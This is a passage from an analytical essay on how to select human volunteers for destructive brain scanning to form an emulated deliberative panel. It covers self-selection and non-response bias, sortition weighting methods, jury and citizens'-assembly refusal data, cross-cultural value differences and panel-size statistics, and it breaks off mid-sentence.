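Living volunteers must be willing to let the scan destroy their brains. Healthy people with young children or elderly parents have strong reasons to refuse, even if they like the idea. People with few dependants can agree more easily, and so can those who think they would survive as the emulation, since they see the scan as a risk rather than as certain death. Presumably far fewer people would volunteer if they expected to die in order to help others.

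This filter is a particular problem for a panel meant to think about the long-term future. If nearly everyone in the pool already believes that software can be conscious and that a person can survive as a program, most panellists will have partly decided whether to fill other star systems with artificial minds before they start deliberating.

Brain preservation companies may apply the filter in advance. Nectome plans to ask clients whether they would want to be early adopters if revival became possible or wait until it was well established, and whether they would accept uploading if biological revival were still out of reach. Their answers would guide what happens to their brains. The first people scanned from such a collection would therefore be those who had chosen to go early and accepted uploading, and they would be bolder than the other clients, who are already an unusual group.

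Employers could shape the pool too. Nectome's chief executive, Jessica Radley, is enthusiastic about companies offering preservation as a staff benefit. *Nectome all that I know* expects the natural customers to be businesses close to transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology. Such a benefit would remove the price barrier for their employees and families, but the pool would stay close to the technology industry. Governments have never chosen anyone for a brain scan, but they have chosen people for other dangerous new ventures. When NASA picked its first seven astronauts in 1959, it considered only military test pilots, and all seven were white men. NASA had sensible reasons for wanting test pilots, and a state that scanned people might have equally sensible reasons for wanting soldiers, scientists or officials it already trusted.

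The first emulations would probably influence who was scanned next. Only they would know what the change was like, so a project should ask them which candidates were likely to cope. Suppose the first ten templates for a panel of 100 are computer scientists who live alone, and they find emulated life bearable. They might advise against a candidate who prays in a congregation every week or who has never spent a night away from her grandchildren, and they might be right that she would suffer. But if the project followed such advice for the remaining 90 places, the panel would consist of people who don't much miss what most people live for.

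### Whether money or terminal illness would change the mix

A serious project could offer free scans at public expense, pay volunteers, or invite people who are already dying, rather than recruit from cryonics clubs.

Public funding would remove the price barrier, and preservation itself need not be expensive. *Questioning assumptions* estimates that storing a brain in fluid long-term, as brain banks already do, might cost $300 per person, though Sparks spends most of its fee on reaching the patient quickly. In the survey by Gillett and colleagues, 37 per cent of respondents said they would be significantly more likely to sign up if cryopreservation cost the same as cremation. But 44 per cent said the same about being able to specify the conditions of their revival, so control may matter to people at least as much as money.

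The YouGov poll's question didn't mention a price, so it gives a rough idea of the gender imbalance that would remain if price were no obstacle. In a group with equal numbers of men and women, about 68 per cent of those who wanted to live forever would be male. That is closer to balance than Marty's 85 per cent, but only a little closer than Alcor's 74. Free scanning would probably do more to bring in poorer people than to bring in women.

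Payment could go further, and might even attract people who dislike the whole idea. The scan kills the template, so the money would go to the family, and the pool would gain poor people who care a great deal about their relatives. The farmer might well be one of them. This would correct some of the bias towards rich, childless technologists, but it would also mean asking poor people to die for money. Those who accepted would not be typical of the poor, either. Gillett and colleagues noted that even their gift-card draw might attract respondents with a gambler's mindset, and a project that offered a fortune to people's heirs would also select for desperation.

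Terminal patients are the most promising volunteers, because someone with weeks to live loses much less by being scanned. They also come from every class and occupation. However, fixation works best within minutes of death, so in practice it depends on assisted dying, which lets the team plan for a known hour. In Oregon, two doctors must agree that the patient has less than six months to live, and the patient normally has to make a written request and two spoken requests 15 days apart. *Nectome all that I know* describes out-of-state clients renting a place to stay for a few weeks while they complete these steps. According to Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026), ethicists warn that combining assisted dying with a commercial preservation service could test the intent of the law and raise problems of consent. The hope of waking up might persuade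 some patients to die sooner than they otherwise would.

A pool of terminal patients would also be much older than the population, and would leave out people who reject assisted dying on religious grounds. Its members would come from the few places that allow it, which include more than a dozen American jurisdictions, Canada, much of Australia and several European countries. The farmer would not be in the pool, because she is 40 and healthy, and Indian law does not let doctors prescribe lethal drugs.

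## Refusal to be scanned and what weighting can repair

Nearly everyone the project invited to be scanned would probably refuse. How much this would distort the panel depends on who refuses and why. The closest evidence comes from citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people chosen partly by lot study a public question and make recommendations. Most people invited to join one decline, even though it takes only a few days or weekends.

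### Refusal in citizens' assemblies

Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, examined acceptance rates in a database kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Among the 343 cases with a usable figure, the median rate was 4 per cent. Nine in ten were below 11 per cent, and only four cases were above 40 per cent. These numbers are rough because about half the entries have no figure and organisers count acceptance in different ways. For a British assembly on Brexit in 2017, 2,742 of the 5,000 people contacted expressed interest in principle, but only 1,155 agreed to enter the pool, so the organisers could have reported either 55 or 23 per cent.

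*Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics* (Jacquet, 2017) draws on interviews with 34 people who had turned down an invitation to one of three Belgian assemblies. Only about 3 per cent of those invited had accepted, though the organisers covered travel, food and childcare but paid no fee. People often said they wanted to keep their time for family or work, had other plans that day, or doubted that the assembly would change anything. Less often, they felt they knew too little, disliked speaking in groups, or distrusted politics so much that they saw the invitation as manipulation.

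Of these six reasons, only the clash of dates is close to random, because whether someone has a wedding to attend that weekend has little to do with their opinions. The others reflect how people see themselves and what they care about, and several would be even stronger reasons to refuse a scan. One mother of three told Jacquet that her weekends belonged to her family, so she would be very unlikely to give up the rest of her life for a scan. Someone who suspects politicians of staging a consultation is also unlikely to trust a technology project to scan their brain.

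Refusers can also differ in ways organisers rarely measure. Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues, in *Representative Personalities?*, studied a series of Austrian assemblies held in 2023 on the lessons of the pandemic. The national statistics office invited 14,999 people, whose age, sex and education matched the population's. The researchers measured participants' locus of control, which is how far people believe their own actions, rather than luck or other people, determine what happens to them. Participants averaged 3.95 on a five-point scale, against 3.50 in a survey of the general population, a gap of more than 0.6 standard deviations. People who doubt that they control their own lives may also have different views on how far humanity should try to control its future, and such people were scarce in these assemblies.

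### The size of the error

Non-response bias is the error that arises when those who refuse differ, in what matters, from those who agree. A standard formula in survey statistics gives its size. Let *q* be a person's participation probability, the chance that they would agree to be scanned if invited. Let *y* stand for something they value, for example 1 if they support filling other star systems with artificial minds and 0 if they don't. Someone with a *q* of 4 per cent is ten times as likely to end up in the pool as someone with a *q* of 0.4 per cent. The pool's average is therefore one in which each person counts in proportion to *q*:

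average of *y* in the pool = E[*qy*] / E[*q*]

Here E means the average over the whole population. The covariance of *q* and *y*, which measures how far they rise and fall together, equals E[*qy*] − E[*q*]E[*y*]. Subtracting the true average, E[*y*], from the pool's average therefore leaves

bias = Cov(*q*, *y*) / E[*q*]

Suppose humanity consists of two groups of equal size. In the first, 4 per cent of people agree to be scanned and 60 per cent support the plan for the stars. In the second, 0.4 per cent agree and 30 per cent support the plan. The project sends 50,000 invitations to each group and gets 2,000 volunteers from the first and 200 from the second, so the first group makes up 91 per cent of the pool. Support for the plan is 45 per cent in the population but 57 per cent in the pool. The formula gives the same gap of 12 percentage points, since the covariance of 0.0027 divided by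 the average *q* of 0.022 is about 0.12.

Sending more invitations would leave this bias unchanged, because both groups of volunteers would grow in proportion. A low acceptance rate does not cause bias by itself either. If both groups accepted at 0.4 per cent, the bias would be zero. But when the average rate is low, the two groups' rates can differ by a large ratio. If 90 per cent of people accepted on average, the rates of two equal groups could differ by no more than 100 per cent to 80, and the bias in this example would be less than two points.

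### How the correction works

Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, devised a way to undo self-selection bias when choosing a panel. They tested it on data from Climate Assembly UK, whose 110 members met in 2020 to discuss how the country could reach net zero emissions.

The method begins by estimating *q* for each volunteer. Organisers know the age, education and other characteristics of volunteers but nothing about people who never reply, so they cannot tell from the pool alone whether young people are scarce because they refuse or because the country has few of them. Flanigan and colleagues therefore compared the pool with 1,915 respondents to a general population survey. They assumed that *q* is a baseline rate multiplied by one factor for each characteristic, as if a person tossed a weighted coin for each possible reason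 to refuse and joined only if every coin came up heads. They then found the factors that best explained how the pool differed from the survey, given the overall acceptance rate.

About 2.9 per cent of the people reached volunteered, or 1,715 of an estimated 60,000. Highly educated, older, urban, male and non-white people were more likely to volunteer. The lowest estimate of *q* for anyone in the pool was 0.78 per cent.

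Next, each volunteer gets a chance of selection proportional to 1/*q*. In the two-group example, the weights are 25 for the first group and 250 for the second. For a panel of 100, a volunteer from the first group has a 2.5 per cent chance of a seat and a volunteer from the second has a 25 per cent chance, so each group can expect 50 seats. Everyone invited then has the same overall chance of reaching the panel, one in a thousand (4 per cent times 2.5 per cent in the first group, and 0.4 per cent times 25 per cent in the second).

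The last step rounds these chances to an actual panel. The algorithm randomly adjusts them up and down until each is 0 or 1, keeping the total equal to the panel size and each quota group's total close to where it started. It chooses the adjustments so that every volunteer keeps their original chance of being selected.

The accompanying theorem shows that, as the number of invitations grows, everyone in the population has a chance of a seat that is at least close to *k*/*n*, where *k* is the number of seats and *n* the population size. It also shows that every panel the algorithm produces keeps each quota group within a band around its proportional share, though the band can be wide when invitations are limited. For Climate Assembly UK, the theorem would have allowed a group owed 55 of the 110 seats to receive anything from 22 to 88. When Flanigan and colleagues ran the algorithm on the real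 pool, no group ended up more than five seats from its share.

The theorem requires each quota group to be big enough to be due at least one seat, which for a panel of 100 means about 80 million people. It also requires everyone's *q* to be above zero, and the lowest *q*, multiplied by the number of invitations, to be much larger than the number of seats. With ten million invitations and 100 seats, a group in which one person in 20,000 accepts would meet this last condition about as well as the most reluctant volunteers in the British pool. The method can therefore work even when some people are extremely reluctant, but the project would have to estimate some tiny probabilities accurately. If it estimated a small group's *q* at twice the true value, the group would lose about half its seats.

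At Climate Assembly UK, people "not at all concerned" about climate change were entitled to 6.5 seats, but only four of them volunteered. Flanigan and colleagues left climate concern out of their main analysis and said the organisers should have sent far more invitations.

### Two failures that weighting cannot fix

Sending more letters would not help with people who refuse on principle, because their *q* is zero. Many of them would be religious, since believers in an afterlife tend to approve less of uploading. Others might think that the emulation would be a machine with someone else's memories, or that nobody should agree to die for a research project. Weighting cannot represent these people, because 1/*q* is undefined when *q* is zero and none of them are in the pool. Flanigan and colleagues acknowledge that a person who is certain to refuse "cannot be guaranteed anything".

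The resulting error is the share of people who always refuse, multiplied by the difference between them and everyone else. Suppose 30 per cent of humanity would always refuse, and 10 per cent of them support the plan for the stars, compared with 50 per cent of everyone else. Support in the population is then 38 per cent, but even a perfectly weighted panel would show 50 per cent.

The people running the project might not notice the problem. If a devout grandmother in a Polish village refused to be scanned, their software would classify her as an older rural woman and estimate her *q* from the older rural women who volunteered. The panel would have the right number of older rural women, but all of them would be people who were willing to have their brains destroyed in a scan.

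The same substitution causes the other failure, which can occur even if everyone's *q* is above zero. Weighting relies on volunteers having the same values as the people in their group who refuse. The farmer from Bihar agreed to be scanned, unlike most of her neighbours, so giving her a larger weight increases the influence of an unusual person.

Weighting can even make the panel worse. Suppose that in the second group above, supporters of the plan accept at 1 per cent and everyone else at about 0.14 per cent. The group's overall acceptance rate is still 0.4 per cent, but 75 per cent of its volunteers support the plan, against 30 per cent of its members. Without weighting, support in the pool is 61 per cent. Weighting raises it to 67.5 per cent, further from the true figure of 45 per cent, because it gives half the seats to a group whose volunteers are so unrepresentative. These numbers are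 invented, and they assume that supporters are seven times as likely to accept. But people who support artificial minds might be more willing to become one.

Real assemblies show these differences. The Austrian participants differed from the public in locus of control even though the comparison survey reflected the assemblies' demographics. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) describes volunteer pools as usually highly self-selected by ideology as well as demographics.

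One response is to treat attitudes as characteristics, alongside age and education. According to *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026), the organisers of a panel on energy demand did this with political views and concern about climate change, though assemblies have not often selected on politics. People seem to care about such attitudes. In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026), respondents choosing between hypothetical assembly members gave much more weight to political alignment and views on the issue than to demographics.

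For the emulated panel, the project could survey the public on whether software can be conscious, whether a person survives uploading and whether humanity should settle the stars, and use the answers to estimate *q*. This would probably remove much of the bias in the example. But it works only for attitudes the designers think to ask about, and 1,000 years of deliberation will raise some questions that nobody has asked yet.

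Spada and Peixoto also object to weighting on the grounds that members of an assembly have equal votes, and that few people would accept a rule that gave some votes more weight than others. Flanigan and colleagues avoid this problem by adjusting people's chances of selection, so every panellist still has one vote. Spada and Peixoto's other objection, that balancing observed characteristics leaves unobserved ones uncorrected, applies to both approaches.

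### Persuading people to accept

A project could also try to change *q* itself. In 2024 the Austrian heiress Marlene Engelhorn asked 50 randomly selected residents to decide how to give away €25 million of her inheritance, and paid them €1,200 for each of six weekends. Haselmayer (2025) reports in *Participation in the Good Council* that 14.2 per cent of the 10,000 people invited signed up, whereas experience elsewhere suggested about 5 per cent would. The publicity, or the appeal of giving away a fortune, may explain some of the increase.

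The volunteers were still skewed. The proportion of university graduates among them was 2.3 times that in the population, and the proportion of people with only compulsory schooling was 0.38 times. People who considered Austria's distribution of wealth fair, a view that mattered a great deal for this council, volunteered at about half their share of the population. But the pool was big enough to fill every quota, including 126 people with only compulsory schooling for 12 seats. Payment therefore helped where acceptance was low but above zero, and weighting works in the same cases. Payment would presumably do little to persuade people who object to scans on principle.

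Rewording the invitation costs almost nothing. Bechtold and colleagues randomly sent people one of three versions of their letter. One made the usual request for ideas and solutions, and another stressed that different personal perspectives mattered. The version about perspectives raised acceptance by around 17 per cent, and the people it brought in had a somewhat lower locus of control, which narrowed the gap with the public but didn't close it. A letter about brain scanning could reassure people who feel unqualified to discuss the future of humanity, but it would still have to tell them that the scan is fatal.

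No existing method can map a living human brain in enough detail to emulate it. If non-destructive scanning became possible, people could agree to it without believing that they would survive as the emulation, because they would go home afterwards. Clashing dates and family duties would matter much less. Yet a man who told Jacquet that he avoided groups, like a bear in its cave, might not want to send a copy of himself to spend 1,000 years with 99 strangers. People who believe that nobody should create such minds would still refuse, and the figures from citizens' assemblies suggest that many others would refuse even a safe procedure.

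### Asking refusers to name a proxy

The project could ask each person who refuses to be scanned to name a willing person who shares their outlook, rather than trying to change the refuser's mind. Many more people might agree to this, because naming a proxy is a much smaller sacrifice than dying. The choice of proxy would also draw on what refusers know about their own values, including things that surveys don't cover. And the panellist would have some authorisation from the people she represents, which a lottery among volunteers doesn't provide.

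A proxy for someone who refuses to be scanned must accept a scan. A woman who refuses because she thinks scanning is a form of suicide could name a cousin who agrees with her about family, charity and God, but the cousin must disagree with her about the scan. That disagreement may matter more than everything they have in common, because the panel has to decide what kinds of minds should exist. Some refusers would have nobody to name. Others would decline to take part at all, including people like Jacquet's most distrustful interviewees, who regarded such exercises as a way for the powerful to claim popular consent.

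Proxies would therefore work best for people who refuse for practical reasons, such as having small children. A mother of three could name a childless sister who thinks much like her. The panel might still have too few parents, but it would be less likely to lack people who think like parents.

### Compulsory scanning

Making participation compulsory might not make the deliberators representative. American courts summon jurors by law, and juries are still unrepresentative. *Unequal Jury Representation and Its Consequences* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2021) examined about 300,000 people who answered jury summonses in Harris County, Texas. Some postal districts had only 30 per cent of the seated jurors expected from their population, and many had more than 200 per cent. The over-represented districts tended to be white and wealthy. Most of the skew was present before lawyers began removing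 candidates, but the data could not show whether it came from faulty address lists or ignored summonses.

The skew affected verdicts. Anwar and colleagues estimate that geographically representative juries would halve the median sentence for Black defendants. Their estimate assumes that the additional jurors from each district would behave like those who already turn up. Weighting makes the same assumption about volunteers and refusers, and the assumption may be wrong here for the same reason.

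More people are avoiding jury service. In 2007 the National Center for State Courts put the average share of people who failed to respond or appear at 9 per cent. *Why Won't They Come?* (2023), by the National Center for State Courts and RTI International, reports that by 2022 the share was 16 per cent nationally and 48 per cent in Harris County. It also describes a survey sent to 5,000 people in the county who had not responded or appeared, of whom just over 200 completed it. They most often cited hardship, such as poor health or trouble at work, and never having received the summons. Only 3 per cent of those asked about further reasons cited religious beliefs, but that share would surely be much higher for a fatal scan.

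Enforcement of jury duty is also weak. CBS News' *What happens when you skip jury duty?* reports that about a quarter of the 10.6 million Californians summoned in one year failed to appear, and that about a fifth of courts never penalise anyone. But when San Francisco paid jurors $100 a day instead of $15, fewer people stayed away and the jury pool became more diverse.

Forcing someone to be scanned means killing them, which is a far greater imposition than a week of jury service. A government prepared to do that would also have trouble getting a useful panellist, because the conscript's emulation could refuse to deliberate, and nobody could trust what it said if the operators threatened it until it cooperated. A less brutal scheme would let people opt out. Harris County excuses people over 70, students and main carers from jury service, and a scanning lottery would need to excuse at least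 the carers. Parents of young children would then be missing, as they would be from a pool of volunteers. If the scheme also excused conscientious objectors, as many military drafts do, it would reach people who were merely reluctant but still leave out those who refuse on principle.

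## Value differences across the world and the danger of narrow samples

The first scanning projects would probably recruit in a few rich countries, where most of the laboratories and funders are. How much this would distort the panel depends on how much people differ between countries, and behavioural scientists disagree about that.

### Whom psychologists study

Psychologists have long drawn conclusions about humanity from narrow samples. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, called the usual subjects WEIRD, short for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. In leading psychology journals between 2003 and 2007, 96 per cent of subjects came from Western industrialised countries, which hold 12 per cent of the world's population, and 68 per cent came from the United States. In the main journal of social psychology, two-thirds of the American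 samples consisted entirely of undergraduates taking psychology courses. An American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to take part in a study as a person outside the West.

A narrow sample does little harm if people are much the same everywhere, or if the people sampled are near the middle of the human range. Henrich and colleagues reviewed cross-cultural experiments and found that Westerners were often at the edge of the range, even in visual perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. American undergraduates judged the lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer, the strongest effect among the 16 societies compared, while San foragers in the Kalahari saw no illusion.

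Other researchers have cited this warning more than 17,000 times, but sampling has changed little. Awad (2025), in *Digital pathways beyond Western-centric participants*, found that 9 per cent of the samples in *Psychological Science* in the first three months of 2023 were non-Western, compared with 10 per cent in 2014. Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues (2026), in *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent*, examined 1,293 samples in British journals from 2021 to 2023. About 68 per cent were Western, 10 per cent were Asian, and 9 per cent came from Latin America, Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined. Most of the remaining studies didn't name a country, and many of their samples were probably Western too. Psychologists now use fewer students, largely because they recruit through websites that pay people to answer surveys, but those people tend to be younger, better educated and less religious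 than their compatriots.

### Fairness and blame in small societies

In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer receives a sum of money and offers part of it to a stranger. If the stranger accepts, both keep their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything. A purely selfish stranger would accept any offer above zero. In industrialised countries, proposers (mostly students) typically offer 40 to 50 per cent, and strangers often refuse offers below about 30 per cent.

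Researchers took this game and related ones to 23 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and subsistence farmers. In some of the smallest, proposers made low offers and nobody refused them. Among 15 societies in the project's second phase, American adults made the second-highest offers, behind the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea. Given how often people refused low offers, the offer that would have earned a proposer the most was five times as high in America as in 70 per cent of the other societies. In a version where the stranger cannot refuse, Americans gave nearly twice as much as the Hadza of Tanzania or the Tsimane of Bolivia. Offers were higher where people bought and sold more of what they used and where they belonged to a world religion. In almost half the societies, some people refused offers that were too generous, which American undergraduates don't do.

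Before these results, three theorists had built an evolutionary model to explain why humans make fair offers. Their model matched the student data only after they added reputation, so they concluded that people had evolved to care about fairness in a world where others were watching. Henrich and colleagues point out that Tsimane theorists with Tsimane data could have fitted the model without reputation, and would have drawn a different conclusion about human nature. A panel of Californians could make the same kind of mistake about what fairness requires, and if it looked odd to nobody on the panel, they might not notice it even after deliberating for 1,000 years.

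The games may exaggerate how deep the differences go. Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, suggest that players in different places interpret the situation differently. One player might see the money as a windfall that belongs to both, and another might see it as the proposer's own. They could then behave differently while agreeing about what fairness means. This would be a milder problem for the panel, since members could explain to each other how they see a case, but only if the panel included someone to present each interpretation.

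Societies also differ in how much a person's intentions affect blame. American law treats a man who picks up the wrong bag by mistake differently from a thief, and most Westerners think it should. Barrett, Bolyanatz, Crittenden and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested how widely people make this distinction. They read short stories about physical harm, poisoning, theft and breaking a food taboo to people in eight small-scale societies, Los Angeles and rural Ukraine. The Americans and Ukrainians gave intentions a lot of weight, but the weight varied elsewhere and was sometimes zero. Mercier notes in *Cultural variation in the mitigation of moral judgments* that the Yasawa of Fiji judged a series of wrongs just as harshly whether or not the person had meant to commit them.

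The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber argued in a blog post, *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, that the study had serious weaknesses in theory and method. The contrast is also less stark than it looks. According to the review *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, people everywhere sometimes judge only the act and its outcome. A European driver, for example, pays a speeding fine whether or not she meant to speed. Some habits of judgment also seem to be shared. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports that people in five small-scale and two large-scale societies tended to condemn wrongs less if they happened long ago or far away, or if a local authority had approved them. A panel with this habit might be too lenient when it has to judge acts in distant star systems.

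### Measuring cultural distance

Experiments like these cover a few dozen societies at most. *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology* (Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues, 2020) compares whole countries using the fixation index, which geneticists use to measure how far two populations have separated. It treats each question in the World Values Survey as a gene and each answer as a variant of that gene, using data from 170,247 people in 80 countries.

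The index is the share of all the variation in answers that lies between the two populations. Let *H*<sub>T</sub> be the chance that two people drawn from both countries together give different answers, and *H*<sub>g</sub> the chance that two people from the same country do:

index = (*H*<sub>T</sub> − *H*<sub>g</sub>) / *H*<sub>T</sub>

If half of each country answers yes, the index is 0. If everyone in one country says yes and everyone in the other says no, it is 1. If two-thirds say yes in one country and one-third in the other, *H*<sub>T</sub> is 1/2 and *H*<sub>g</sub> is 4/9, so the index is about 0.11. Averaging the index over all the questions gives the cultural distance between two countries.

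| Country | Distance from the United States | Distance from China |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.026 | 0.135 |
| Singapore | 0.038 | 0.124 |
| Great Britain | 0.046 | 0.172 |
| India | 0.093 | 0.106 |
| Japan | 0.115 | 0.118 |
| Norway | 0.124 | 0.206 |
| China | 0.150 | – |
| Vietnam | 0.182 | 0.057 |
| Egypt | 0.234 | 0.186 |

Norway is slightly further from the United States in values than Japan is, so a panel split into "Western" and "non-Western" seats would miss much of the variation. Knowing how far two countries are from a third also tells us little about how far they are from each other. Sweden and Colombia are about equally far from the United States, and about equally far from China, yet the distance between them is 0.261.

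Values also vary within countries. The average distance between regions is 0.11 in India, 0.09 in the European Union, 0.05 in China and only 0.01 in the United States. On average, two Indian regions differ slightly more than India differs from the United States. The farmer from Bihar may be a poor stand-in for someone from the far south of India. An all-American panel would be worse, because the United States is unusually uniform.

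### Disagreement among compatriots

Every distance from the United States or China is below 0.3. Even between the United States and Egypt, more than three-quarters of the variation in answers lies within the two countries. In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) similarly found more consensus than disagreement about values across countries. They used three large data sets, two of which covered more than 60 countries each. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to autonomy, competence and good relations with others. Only conformity values, such as obedience, fit the pattern expected if each country had its own shared culture.

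How much nationality matters to people's views depends on the subject. In *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"*, Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025) analysed the answers of 87,882 people in 59 countries to 243 survey items. Country accounted for 31 per cent of the variation in views on sexuality and 26 per cent for religion, but only 13 per cent for the economy and 9 per cent for science and technology. It accounted for less than half of the variation on every item. Saucier and colleagues (2014) also found the largest differences in religion, family roles and ethnic nationalism. This is a problem for the project because questions about what kinds of minds should exist, and whether people should be born and have parents, probably have more in common with religion and family than with economics.

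These shares may be too low, because people who tick the wrong box or answer on a whim add to the variation within their country. Without such errors, national differences would account for a somewhat larger share.

The strongest experimental evidence for similarity comes from Many Labs 2, a 2018 project that repeated 28 psychological studies with 15,305 people in 36 countries. Only three of the 28 effects differed clearly between more and less WEIRD samples. However, about half the effects failed to replicate overall, and effects that are absent everywhere can't vary much between samples.

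Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues, in *A Problem in Theory and More*, raise a more damaging objection about the sample. Thirty-nine per cent of the participants were in the United States, and the rest came mainly from universities and an online work platform. The average participant's country was culturally closer to the United States than Germany is. Simulations showed that a study designed this way had little chance of detecting cultural differences. Schimmelpfennig's team includes all three researchers who wrote the original WEIRD article, so they have a position to defend, but the make-up of the sample is a matter of record. When they re-analysed the data using cultural distance and participants' countries of birth, they still couldn't get a clear answer, because the people who might have differed were mostly missing. Their criticism therefore doesn't vindicate the opposite view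 either.

A scanning project could easily repeat this mistake by recruiting from 36 countries and calling its volunteers a global panel, even though most of them had attended similar universities and worked in similar offices.

### National quotas

Quotas by nation are the obvious remedy, but they would do less than most people expect. Let *ρ* be the share of the variation in answers that lies between countries, and *σ*² the variance of individual answers. If the project could draw *n* people at random from the whole world, the variance of the panel's average would be *σ*²/*n*. If it instead gave every country its exact share of seats and drew at random within each, chance could no longer favour one country over another, and the variance would fall to

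(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*n*

If a yes-or-no question divides the world evenly, *σ*² is 0.25, and a panel of 100 people chosen without quotas has a typical error of 5 percentage points. National quotas reduce the error to about 4.8 points if *ρ* is 9 per cent, as for science and technology, and only to 4.2 points if *ρ* is 31 per cent, as for sexuality. In practice the gain would be smaller, since most countries have too few people to be due a seat.

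A panel from a single country would still not be enough. The typical gap between one country's average and the world's is the square root of *ρσ*². On the same question, that is 15 points when *ρ* is 9 per cent and 28 points when it is 31 per cent. Country averages can therefore differ widely even when country accounts for a small share of the variance. Spreading the seats over a dozen very different countries matters much more than giving each country exactly the right number of seats.

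The bigger danger is then that volunteers are unrepresentative of their own countries. Suppose *ρ* is 9 per cent and volunteers in every country differ from their compatriots in the same direction, by a third of a standard deviation. Even if the panel met every national quota, it would be wrong by about 16 points, slightly more than the typical error of a panel from one country. A difference of that size is plausible, since the gap in locus of control at the Austrian assemblies was about twice as large. The project would therefore do better to use some of its quotas for divisions within countries, such as religion, schooling, and urban or rural residence. Which divisions to use is a question for the design of the lottery.

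### Ten million answers about moral dilemmas

The largest collection of moral choices shows how hard it is to reach the people a global sample needs. It comes from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors what an automated car should do in a moral dilemma. Awad, who led the project, reports that over ten million people from more than 230 countries and territories made over 100 million decisions on the site. Countries fell into three large clusters based on these preferences. The team used the site's popularity to run another study in 42 countries on three versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can sacrifice one person to save several.

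But the Moral Machine's participants were self-selected. Awad acknowledges that such projects mostly reach internet users and highly educated people, and that they measure moral views through short, pictorial prompts. Educated people in non-Western countries also tend to resemble Westerners, so a world map based on their answers probably makes countries look more alike than they are. The Moral Machine had 100,000 times as many participants as the panel would have members, and that didn't correct the skew.

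We also can't safely guess what the missing people would have said. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports that a horticultural population in Nicaragua showed high acceptance of the utilitarian answer to trolley problems, though one might expect subsistence farmers, who live among relatives and neighbours they know well, to be unwilling to sacrifice one person for several. People who approve of uploading also tend to be more utilitarian, and adding villagers to a panel of such people wouldn't necessarily balance it.

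### Values, beliefs and habits of reasoning

People can disagree because they want different things, believe different things about the world, or reason differently. These kinds of disagreement don't matter equally to a panel that will deliberate for 1,000 years.

Fundamental values are what people want for its own sake, such as safety for their children. If Fischer and Schwartz are right, a panel drawn from only a few places could match humanity fairly well on many of these values.

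Factual beliefs vary more than values do, at least if they include beliefs about God and the soul. A panellist who thinks software can't feel pain will vote differently on artificial minds from one who thinks it can, even if both hate suffering. More evidence might resolve some of these disagreements, but it is uncertain whether differences in general shrink under reflection.

Habits of reasoning include whether people consider intentions when they assign blame, and how much they discount the distant future. These habits matter more than their place in surveys suggests, because panellists would use them to evaluate every new argument, including arguments about which habits to keep. They also seem to vary between populations. Of the three effects that clearly differed between samples in Many Labs 2, one concerned when people call a side effect intentional and another styles of reasoning. Henrich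 and colleagues cite experiments in which the Tsimane discounted future rewards ten times as steeply as WEIRD people. Such steep discounting might be a sensible response to a precarious life rather than a lasting habit. If so, an emulated Tsimane farmer who no longer had to worry about food might become more patient.

A panel can match humanity's values and still fail to represent the different ways people judge blame. Suppose a plan to fill other star systems with artificial minds carries a small risk that, by accident, the minds will suffer terribly. Every panellist agrees that suffering is bad and that the risk is small. Those who judge by intention would consider such an accident a tragedy but not a crime, and might approve the plan. Someone who judges as the Yasawa did in the experiment might say that those who caused the suffering would be as guilty as if they had planned it, and vote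 against. If everyone on the panel judges by intention, it might be that nobody raises this objection. World Values Survey data would not have revealed the problem, because the survey's questions are mostly about what people value and believe. To find out how candidates reason, the project would have to test them in their own languages, using stories and games as well as questionnaires, and ask them afterwards what they thought the task was about.

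## How many deliberators are enough

The number of deliberators a project needs depends mainly on their task. The size of the population makes almost no difference to most of the calculations, even though a hundred people seem far too few to represent eight billion.

The simplest calculations assume that the project draws panellists at random from all of humanity and that everyone it picks agrees to be scanned. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) calls such a draw unrealistic, since many people refuse. The calculations give a best case, because a bigger panel doesn't reduce the bias that refusals cause.

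### Estimating a majority

Suppose a share *p* of the population supports a proposal, and the project draws *k* people at random. About 95 per cent of the time, the share of supporters on the panel will differ from *p* by no more than

margin of error = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*k*)

Spada and Peixoto consider an assembly of 40 members, the median size in the OECD database. If 60 per cent of the public supports a policy, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so anywhere from 45 to 75 per cent of the members might support it before they deliberate. For a panel of 100, the margin is just under 10 points.

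Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people, because the margin shrinks with the square root of their number. A margin of 5 points takes about 370 people in a town of 20,000, according to Spada's *Reflections on the representativeness of citizens' assemblies and similar innovations*. For all of humanity, it takes about 385.

Whether a margin of error of 10 points matters depends on how divided people are. If 60 per cent of humanity supports a plan, opponents will outnumber supporters on fewer than 2 per cent of random panels of 100. If 52 per cent supports it, the figure is about 31 per cent. Spada and Peixoto conclude that the acceptable margin is a political rather than a statistical choice.

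They also report that several handbooks for organisers recommend requiring a majority of around 80 per cent, and that some people defend small assemblies by arguing that such a rule makes up for sampling error. Even a threshold of 60 votes would protect a panel of 100 fairly well against sampling error, because if humanity were evenly split, a proposal would reach 60 votes less than 3 per cent of the time. But a proposal that 55 per cent of humanity supported would reach 60 votes only about 18 per cent of the time, so the rule strongly favours whatever happens when the panel can't agree.

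### Including a minority

A random panel of *k* people contains nobody from a group that makes up a share *p* of the population with probability

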